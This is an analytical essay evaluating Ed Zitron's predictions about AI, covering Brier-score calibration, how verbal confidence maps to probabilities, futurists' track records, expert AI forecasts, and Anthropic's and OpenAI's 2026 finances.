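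### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how sure forecasters are and how often they are right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster was overconfident.

The standard way to score such forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked at 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. When they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones, but they were too confident when they predicted rain.

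The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of predictions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Brier's original version gives scores twice as large.) Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 60%, and only the first two happen. The squared differences between f and o are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is their average, about 0.15. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

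The square makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces f, the score to expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p. Someone who privately thinks 70% and announces 99.9% should expect about 0.30 instead of 0.21. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

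### One miss in a million

Luu attaches a confidence level to his own serious predictions so that he can check his calibration later. He says that quite a few have been wrong, but that he was never anywhere near as sure of those as Zitron sounds. As examples of Zitron's tone, he cites the remarks that Google's chief executive should have been fired over the Gemini target and that OpenAI's revenue forecast resembled a financial crime. Only the first prediction was clearly wrong. Based on the wording, Luu would put Zitron's confidence in a number of the failed predictions at "6 9s or above", meaning at least 99.9999%. A forecaster that sure should be wrong once in a million times, so Luu thinks that even one miss would show extreme overconfidence.

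For various levels of confidence, the table shows the penalty for a miss and the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster misses at least one of ten independent predictions.

| Stated confidence | Brier cost of a miss | Chance of at least one miss in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.49 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 1% |
| 99.9999% | 0.999998 | 0.001% |

A miss at Luu's six nines gets almost the same Brier score as a miss at 99.9%, because the score can't go above 1. Luu's argument depends on the last column, where the two levels do differ. At 99%, the chance of one or more misses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, which is a little suspicious but could easily be bad luck, while at six nines bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

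Zitron's predictions aren't independent, but that doesn't help his case. If ten predictions each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, however they are connected. The connections do make it more likely that several fail together.

### Padding a record with safe predictions

Luu uses the Brier score to explain why he left out Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise more money. He says near-tautologies contribute essentially nothing to the score, but that an unlimited number of them would make it meaningless. Both are true, because each adds almost nothing to the total error but adds one to the number of predictions that the total is divided by.

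Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 99.9% confidence and all ten fail. The score is 0.998, about as bad as possible. The forecaster then adds ninety near-tautologies, also at 99.9%, and they all come true. Each costs 0.000001, so the new score is

(10 × 0.998 + 90 × 0.000001) / 100 ≈ 0.10

That is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, although the forecaster was wrong on every question that anyone would have asked.

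Hit rates have the same weakness. In his 2022 review of futurists, Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, but noted that Caplan relied mostly on very conservative predictions. Caplan's predictions weren't near-tautologies, though, because they disagreed with predictions other people had made.

The remedy is to score a second forecaster on the same questions as a baseline. Suppose the baseline forecaster also gives the ninety easy predictions 99.9%, but gives the ten hard ones 50%. The baseline score is 0.025, and the padded score of 0.10 is four times as bad. Without the ninety easy predictions, the baseline score is 0.25 and the first forecaster's is 0.998, which is still four times as bad. Padding shrinks both scores in the same proportion, so it can't change the comparison.

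This works only if the baseline forecaster also does well on the easy questions. Compared with someone who says 50% to everything, a record padded with easy questions would again look better. For weather forecasts, a natural baseline is how often it usually rains. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so saying 30% every day would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecaster scored about 0.10.

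Comparing forecasts with a baseline also exposes absurd predictions made with modest confidence. Luu quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1971 that he would take "even money" that England wouldn't exist in 2000. If "even money" means 50%, his penalty for being wrong is only 0.25, but anyone who gave England a 99.9% chance of surviving would have had a penalty of 0.000001.

### Turning insults into probabilities

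The weakest part of Luu's argument is the six nines (99.9999%) of confidence, which he inferred from Zitron's rhetoric. Even official scales for expressing uncertainty aren't that precise. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reproduces the scales of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose top terms, "almost certain" and "virtually certain", both cover 99% to 100%. Neither scale has a term that distinguishes a one-in-200 chance of being wrong from a one-in-a-million chance.

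Ordinary readers hear even less certainty in such words. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 articles in which people had translated words for probability into numbers. On average, people took "impossible" to mean about 7% and "definite" about 95%. An average reader would therefore take a writer who calls something impossible to be about 93% sure that it won't happen.

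Those averages probably make the words look weaker than they are. Nobody can answer below 0%, so a few odd answers can pull the average up. If 93 people in 100 took "impossible" to mean 0% and seven misread the scale and answered 100%, the average would be 7%. The studies also disagreed considerably. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested AI models against an older benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. In that benchmark, the averages for "impossible" and "certain" are close to the ends of the scale and add up to 98%. But "certain" still averages no more than about 98%, far short of six nines.

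Unhedged statements are no easier to translate into probabilities. Luu could reasonably read Zitron's unhedged claim that "The models aren't going to get better" as certain. But *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, a paper on how people read moral dilemmas, notes that earlier work gave no clear evidence that everyone takes "will" to mean 100%.

Insults are harder still, because they may not be about probability. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* gives the example of someone saying it took a million years to get a restaurant table. The speaker is expressing a feeling about the wait and doesn't expect anyone to believe the number. When Zitron wrote that Pichai should have been fired, he was mostly expressing contempt. He also called the target unrealistic, so he clearly thought Google would miss it. But his contempt would have sounded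 much the same whether he was 90% or 99.9999% sure.

Other researchers have graded confidence from wording, though much more coarsely than Luu does. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) collected 1.6 million predictions people posted on Twitter around the 2012 baseball playoffs. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, and a prediction that it would "beat" the other as not confident. Even this division is questionable, since "destroy" may describe a big win rather than a likely one. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues graded what politicians and pundits said around the 2008 US election on a scale from 1 (no chance) to 5 (will absolutely occur). A scale like that could separate Zitron's firmest predictions from his hedged ones, but his wording doesn't support much finer distinctions.

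It would also show that Zitron isn't equally sure of everything. The Q2 2026 deadline for the bubble was his best guess, which might mean only 60% or 70% confidence, even though it sounds firm. He used ordinary probability words when he called several more huge funding rounds for OpenAI "very, very unlikely". Luu applies the six nines only to "a number of" the failures, so he may agree that Zitron's confidence varied.

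Commentators also have a reason to sound surer than they are. Smith and Wooten estimate that a professional pundit who predicted every playoff game correctly would gain about 3.5% more followers, while one who was always confident would gain almost 17% more. These are correlations from baseball tweets, so they may not carry over to technology newsletters. But in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, the psychologist says the media also flock to pundits who project a lot of confidence and can build a powerful story around it.

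If Zitron writes for effect, his private views may be better calibrated than his published ones. That is a poor defence, because his readers see only what he publishes. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who suspects that writing this way also affects the writer. A provocative position attracts attention, the writer takes it further, and eventually it becomes "an identity, a personal brand". If so, Zitron may now be as certain as he sounds.

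### If Zitron was less sure than he sounded

The forecaster's exact level of confidence matters most when a critic has only a few examples. Three of Zitron's failed predictions were about Cursor's price, Gemini's users and models not getting better. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 90% sure each time would expect three misses in 30 predictions. One who was 99% sure would expect three in 300, and one who was 99.9999% sure would expect three in three million.

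If Luu's number is right, Zitron would have to make about three million predictions before we would expect three failures. He can't have made that many, so it doesn't matter how anyone picked the three. At 99%, he would need about three hundred predictions, which would be a lot even for someone so prolific. At 90%, he would need only about thirty, which he could easily have made. Three failures chosen by a critic would then be almost no evidence about his calibration, and a reviewer would have to count the successes as well.

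Luu's longer list does better, because its result hardly depends on the number. If a forecaster is equally sure of every prediction, with confidence c above 50%, then beating someone who always says 50% takes a hit rate above

(c + 0.5) / 2

To score as well as a coin flip, a forecaster who is 70% sure must be right 60% of the time, one who is 90% sure must be right 70% of the time, and one who is nearly certain must be right almost 75% of the time. Luu found that nearly all of the resolved predictions he scored were wrong, so Zitron would score worse than a coin flip on that list at any confidence above 50%. Luu therefore didn't need the six nines to show that the predictions on the list were overconfident, though this doesn't correct for ChatGPT's part in choosing them.

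A reviewer could also avoid guessing numbers by collecting everything that Zitron called "very unlikely" and counting how much of it happened. Wang (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, measures the calibration of people such as radiologists from the phrases they use, and notes that earlier work on AI models gave each phrase a fixed number, such as 90% for "high confidence". Counting would work for phrases that Zitron uses often, but not for his demand that Google fire its chief executive, which he has presumably made too rarely for anyone to work out a rate.

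### What a commentator would have to publish

A commentator who wanted a proper score would have to give each prediction a probability, a deadline and a source for checking the outcome. Zitron could have written that Google had a 5% chance of reporting 500 million monthly Gemini users by the end of 2025. Because Google did report that many, his Brier score for the prediction would have been about 0.90. He could have given that probability and still argued that Pichai should be fired.

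The number has to be in the same sentence as "unlikely", because a glossary that explains the word wouldn't be enough. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving readers a conversion table made their interpretations only slightly more consistent. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested formats on 924 people, including one that put the number in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

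The commentator would also need to keep all the predictions in one public list, adding each one before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise critics and fans can pick only the predictions that support their view. The same goes for Luu, who says he records his confidence levels only for himself. Until he publishes them, readers have to take his word that he has never been wrong when he was as sure as Zitron sounds.

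## Comparing the record with other forecasters

Bold predictions about technology usually fail, so how bad Zitron's record looks depends partly on the comparison group. Luu uses the futurists he reviewed in 2022.

### Luu's review of futurists

Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods work. To avoid picking the forecasters himself, he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to check. He used a book for most forecasters, a Wikipedia list for Ray Kurzweil and an interview for the designer Buckminster Fuller. He didn't finish *Visions*, by the physicist Michio Kaku, but he scored every prediction from the beginning to somewhere in the middle so that he wouldn't cherry-pick.

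All of the futurists Luu could judge did badly. Without any successes to compare them with, he couldn't tell good methods from bad ones, so he added forecasters he remembered as having done well: the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. He admits that choosing from memory could introduce quite a few biases.

| Forecaster | Share correct | Main approach |
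| --- | --- | --- |
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Expected quantum technology and faster science to transform most fields |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Expected exponential growth to continue almost everywhere |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | 10% | Extended existing trends |
| Steve Yegge | 50% | Predicted moderate changes in his own industry |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Bet against other people's extreme claims |

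Caplan's 100% comes from his own count of 23 bets, and he was lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Luu gives the Microsoft leaders no percentage because their memos had no dates, but he found their view of the future about as accurate as Yegge's and more ambitious.

The better forecasters knew their subjects in detail. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, and he expected cell phones to spread quickly, but he still concluded that people would have a huge number of lines at home by 2005. In 2004, the year Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, Yegge wrote that whoever gave ordinary people one place online to socialize, learn and be entertained would get very rich. Luu found in an earlier post that most of Yegge's misses came from underestimating how long a new product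 takes to displace an old one.

They also judged their own predictions harshly. Yegge read Luu's review and thought people had scored him too generously. The futurists mostly advertised their hits, which anyone who makes enough predictions can do. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise.

Knowledge alone wasn't enough to forecast well. Microsoft CEO Steve Ballmer had information as good as his predecessors' and still said the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share. Luu chose the good forecasters knowing they had done well, so his explanation of their success is a plausible hypothesis that he hasn't tested on anyone new. It agrees with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people who apply one big idea to everything forecast poorly. Luu says he avoided other evaluations of forecasting methods until he had written 98%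 of the review.

Luu calls Zitron "a kind of anti-Yegge". He thinks Yegge's predictions were better than their raw score, because the reasoning was good and the direction usually right, while Zitron's are worse than theirs. Zitron reads company filings, which is more research than most of the futurists did, but he fits nearly everything he finds there to one idea, that technology companies have run out of real growth and are hiding it.

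### How Kurzweil got both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil's fans often say that 86% of his predictions came true. That figure comes from Kurzweil's own *How My Predictions Are Faring*, where he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Hines's *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, Kurzweil rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups, 127 of 147. Kurzweil was still using the figure in a 2017 interview with Fortune, and when asked for a prediction he got wrong, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

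Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored that list and found 4 of 59 predictions correct.

In the essay on Zitron, Luu mistakenly says Kurzweil's 7% applies to "the exact predictions he allegedly got 86% right". The Wikipedia list includes many predictions for 2019, which Kurzweil couldn't have graded as of the end of 2009. The two lists overlap, but part of the gap between the scores is because Luu graded different and longer-range predictions.

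Other people have graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one from true to false. Malo Bourgon set up a separate assessment with volunteers on the site Youtopia.

| Who graded | Predictions | Counted as right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
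| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59, many for 2019 | 7% |

The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise". The first four rows concern the same book and year, but the scores range from 30% to 94%, and the graders disagreed on how many predictions the book contains.

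Some of the disagreement comes from how graders divide a sentence into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second true, giving one correct prediction out of two. A grader who treats the sentence as a single prediction would count it as wrong.

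Luu grades compound predictions strictly. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because the "and" requires both parts to be true. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that people in 1999 would have dismissed the prediction even if it had covered only neural networks. Every large language model is a neural network, so one of Kurzweil's best guesses about AI counts as a failure under Luu's rule.

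The results also depend on how the grades are combined. Armstrong later had volunteers grade 105 of the predictions for 2019. Luu calculates that only 3 of them have an average grade that rounds to "true", while "true" is the most common grade for 14.

A more generous grader would presumably also give Zitron some credit, such as half credit for saying that Cursor was dying when it was losing market share. But his best-known failures leave less room for interpretation than Kurzweil's prediction of intelligent roads. For example, he predicted that $10 billion wasn't a plausible price for a company that sold for $60 billion.

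### Kurzweil in reverse

Luu considers Zitron's reasoning about average for a futurist, which is a low standard. Buckminster Fuller, for example, thought we would be able to send people by radio because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

Luu finds Zitron closest to Kurzweil because both use numbers to sound authoritative, and both make arguments that fail when someone checks the numbers. His main example for Kurzweil is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the human life span was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. From then on, the average person's remaining life expectancy would never shrink.

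According to Luu's 2022 review, the true figure was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. To reach 1 in ten years, the yearly gain would have to grow by about 17% a year starting from 0.2, compared with about 7% starting from 0.5. Luu says that progress was steady or slowing down. In the 15 years to 2016, Kurzweil pushed the date back 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue has a similar problem. He also renews his forecasts as Kurzweil does, though Luu says Kurzweil predicts endless progress and Zitron predicts none.

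Kurzweil and Zitron both assume that any one technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but Kurzweil also assumes that somebody will always invent another to take over. Zitron put generative AI near the top of its S-curve in 2024 and assumed that nothing would take over. Kurzweil's assumption has been much more accurate for AI models so far, because reinforcement learning produced large gains just as adding more text was producing smaller ones. It worked badly for life expectancy and the speed of computer chips. A forecaster has to look at what researchers in a field are trying next, and Luu criticizes Kurzweil for looking only at the shape of the curve. Zitron at least gave a reason for progress to level off, the shortage of data.

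### Paul Ehrlich and Rodney Brooks

Luu also compares Zitron with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who said he would bet at even odds that England wouldn't exist in 2000. Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and in 1990 he published a sequel with more dire predictions. He had also said that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's harvests rose sharply, and people there had more to eat even as the population doubled.

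Ehrlich, who died in 2026, said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", and he kept warning of a population crisis into this decade. He also once denied ever having made predictions. Luu had expected to find that Ehrlich eventually claimed his warnings had prevented the disaster. Luu sees the same "just you wait" attitude in Zitron, and suggests Zitron may keep predicting the end of AI progress for another 50 years.

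It is too early to say whether Zitron will resemble Ehrlich, who kept making predictions for decades after his dates had passed. Zitron has been forecasting the end of AI progress only since February 2024, and his deadline for the crash passed in the middle of 2026. He has also admitted that models had improved somewhat, and he published the OpenAI accounts that contradicted his own estimate. Ehrlich rarely acknowledged his mistakes about famine and shortages, according to the journalist Dan Gardner, whose criticism Luu quotes. Ehrlich is also the only failed prophet of doom Luu looked up, and a very famous one, so his example shows that someone can continue making such predictions for 50 years, but not that people usually do.

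The roboticist Rodney Brooks shows how a skeptic can avoid the problem. On 1 January 2018 he published a set of dated predictions about technology to temper what he saw as "irrational exuberance" over things like the imminent end of truck-driving jobs. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he repeats his promise to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years.

Brooks gives each event a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both, or says "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) marks 14 of the predictions as entirely accurate. He grades himself, and some of these were easy to get right, since "no earlier than 2019" comes true if nothing happens in 2018. But a "no earlier than" prediction is clearly wrong if the event comes early, and skeptics are most likely to err by expecting events too late.

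### AI companies, experts and enthusiasts

When Zitron's defenders bring up the people who hype AI, Luu replies that other people's errors don't excuse Zitron's. That settles the question of Zitron's accuracy. But readers who stop relying on Zitron will probably rely on someone else, so they still need to know whether the alternatives are better.

Most of the boldest forecasts from AI companies are not due yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Those who said 2026 will probably be wrong, since the best agent still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Two business forecasts that have come due, Google's for Gemini's users and OpenAI's for its 2025 revenue, did well. They are a poor sample, since they are considered here only because Zitron ridiculed them. Companies can also work to meet their own targets,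 as Google did when it moved Google Assistant users to Gemini.

There is better evidence about independent experts. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. This is how likely each group thought the AI results that actually happened were:

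| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would get a Brier score of about 0.95, nearly the worst possible. They underestimated AI specifically rather than technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

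Zitron erred in the same direction as some of the best forecasters available, which is probably the strongest point in his favor. His basic method of expecting things to stay the same isn't foolish either. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change. But a formula that continued the current trend did at least as well, and AI's trend was steeply upward. The tournament's forecasters also made their predictions before GPT-4 came out and left some room for being wrong, while Zitron was still saying in January 2026 that models hadn't improved in a year.

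Experts have continued to guess low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the figure was 30% for the most doubtful quarter of the experts and 81% for the most confident quarter. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, a year after the report and 14 years before 2040.

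The same panel answered new questions in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task could be, measured by the time it takes a human expert, for AI to complete it 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, so AI had almost reached the experts' year-end figure by May.

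People who expect AI to advance quickly did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for two of five AI tests, 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test, and 7 points too high for a programming test. The forecasters also expected the American public to worry about AI much more than it did.

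The survey respondents, who could fairly be called AI enthusiasts, made their biggest error by underestimating revenue, the subject on which Zitron accuses the industry of fantasy. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined run rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were really at about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

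### Why the hit rates can't be ranked

HN Predictions' *The Ledger* collects 14,035 forecasts that people have posted on Hacker News since 2008. It has graded 5,807 of them, of which 41% came true cleanly. Luu found that nearly all of Zitron's resolved predictions were wrong, but this difference alone doesn't show that anonymous commenters are far better forecasters.

The 41% is biased slightly upward, because a prediction that something will happen by 2029 can come true early but usually can't fail until that year. Of the ledger's forecasts for 2029, 162 have come true, 7 have failed and 3,876 are still pending. Leaving out every forecast for 2026 or later lowers the overall rate to about 39%.

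A much bigger problem is that some questions were harder than others. On 12 November 2026, someone predicted that Anthropic would likely go public that month in one of the largest offerings in history. Anthropic went public on 19 November in a record $81 billion offering, and the ledger lists the forecast as a success. Zitron had wrongly written that going public would be "nigh-on impossible" for Anthropic, but he made that prediction long before the event, when predicting either outcome was riskier.

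A made-up example shows how misleading the totals can be:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74% |
| Forecaster B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 35% |

Forecaster B is more accurate than forecaster A on easy questions and twice as accurate on hard ones, but B's overall hit rate is less than half of A's because B mostly tried hard questions.

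Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, ran into this problem when he had researchers score the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. The researchers also rated each prediction's difficulty on a five-point scale, from things people already knew to things no trend suggested. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record but not by Clarke's, and thought many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. He admits there is no clear standard for a good score.

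Luu thinks Karnofsky was too generous, because the researchers counted it as a success when a writer said something "may well" happen, which Luu considers unfalsifiable. Luu's own two reviews use slightly different rules. In 2022 he gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that translation machines would be much better in 2019 than in 1999, even though he called the prediction "basically meaningless". In 2026 he left predictions like that out of Zitron's score. Under the later rule, Kurzweil's score would have been below 7%.

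Many of the futurists' predictions were also for ten or twenty years ahead, while Zitron was often predicting the next year or two. His predictions should have been easier to get right, since Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out.

Forecasts are easiest to compare when they answer nearly the same question, as several did about OpenAI's revenue for 2025. The company forecast it almost exactly, while Zitron doubted that OpenAI would reach its target. The enthusiasts in the survey greatly underestimated the combined revenue of the leading labs.

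## The financial warnings that are not yet settled

Since June 2026 Zitron has written mostly about events that would happen between 2027 and 2030, so nobody can score his predictions yet. He argues that AI companies won't earn enough to pay for the computing they have ordered. Some of his defenders add that customers will switch to cheaper models, and that the debt behind the data centers will pass the losses on to insurers and other lenders. Anthropic has since published its accounts and the press has reported on OpenAI's, so readers can at least check how these warnings look in early December.

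### How much revenue would be enough

In June Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, complained that people were "flippant about what has to happen for me to be wrong". He wrote that AI needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030. Part of his case is the cost of the data centers. He cites an estimate that developers plan 190 gigawatts of them, and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. Zitron puts the total at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but his own figures give more:

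190 × $80 billion = $15.2 trillion

190 × $100 billion = $19 trillion

This mistake weakens his case, so it can't be due to bias. But both totals depend on developers building everything they plan, and Zitron himself says many data centers aren't getting built.

The $3 trillion figure has a date and a threshold, which is more than most of his recent forecasts have. It would still be hard to settle, because it could mean revenue in a single year or the total up to 2030, and nobody publishes AI revenue for the whole industry. Zitron himself complained in November, in *Bursting Bubbles* (Zitron, 2026), that the big cloud companies won't say how much they make from AI.

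Zitron gave Vanity Fair a much smaller number, which Heer quotes in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* Without the "insane financialization", Zitron said, language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". Anthropic alone earned $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so his estimate depends on how much revenue one attributes to financialization, such as sales to startups spending investors' money. Anthropic and OpenAI are now selling at a combined rate of about $118 billion a year, so financialization would have to account for three-quarters of their sales. Some of their customers surely rely on venture capital, but three-quarters seems far too high.

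### Anthropic's accounts

On 20 October, Zitron repeated his view that investors were spending hundreds of billions "to make single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day". Six days later, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that first-half revenue was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Zitron was already wrong if "make" refers to revenue, but closer to the truth if it refers to profit.

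The prospectus also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. This isn't proof of a bubble, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting loss in which no cash left the company. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into its shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

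A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results, described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue earned | Growth over previous quarter | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | | $1.7 billion loss |
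| Second | $11.6 billion | about 150% | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | about 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Growth slowed, as the title of Zitron's June post suggested, but 47% in three months is still very fast. The $5 billion of short-term computing counts against the view that the industry has already built too many data centers, because companies normally buy computing at short notice when they don't have enough.

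These are revenues Anthropic has earned, unlike the $47 billion run-rate revenue that Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports for late May. That run-rate fairly described the second quarter, since four times $11.6 billion is $46.4 billion, but it was nearly three times what the company earned in the whole first half. Zitron had also called it "laughable" that Anthropic might make $34.5 billion in 2027. At its third-quarter pace, the company passed that amount for 2026 in about the first week of October.

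Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic reports some sales gross, before partners take their share, so its revenue looks larger than that of companies that report net. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 20% of each sale (a made-up figure), Anthropic's revenue would be about 10% lower. That difference would matter to an investor, but the $30 billion estimate for the industry would still be too low.

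Zitron's claims about what Anthropic has promised to pay are much better supported. In June he counted $375 billion in commitments for computing and chips, and by November the total was $895.4 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't need the capacity.

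In June, Anthropic was committed to paying suppliers about $41 for every dollar its customers were committed to paying it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had about $10.8 billion in signed contracts still to deliver. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. A supermarket with a long lease also has no contracts with its shoppers, but it usually has years of steady sales to go by. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, which is much the same as what Zitron has been saying.

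Anthropic does have a large financial cushion. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its stock market listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together that is a little under half of the $441 billion. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). This investor eagerness is evidence against the bubble having already burst, but it is poor evidence that there is no bubble, because investors are also eager during bubbles.

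### OpenAI's bad autumn

OpenAI's finances look worse. On 4 December, Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months before and 20% below its plan. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

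If the loss and sales figures are right, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in, since even annual revenue of $50 billion is only $12.5 billion a quarter. The ratio was worse in 2025, when it lost $1.60 per dollar of revenue, but it could tell investors then that sales were growing fast.

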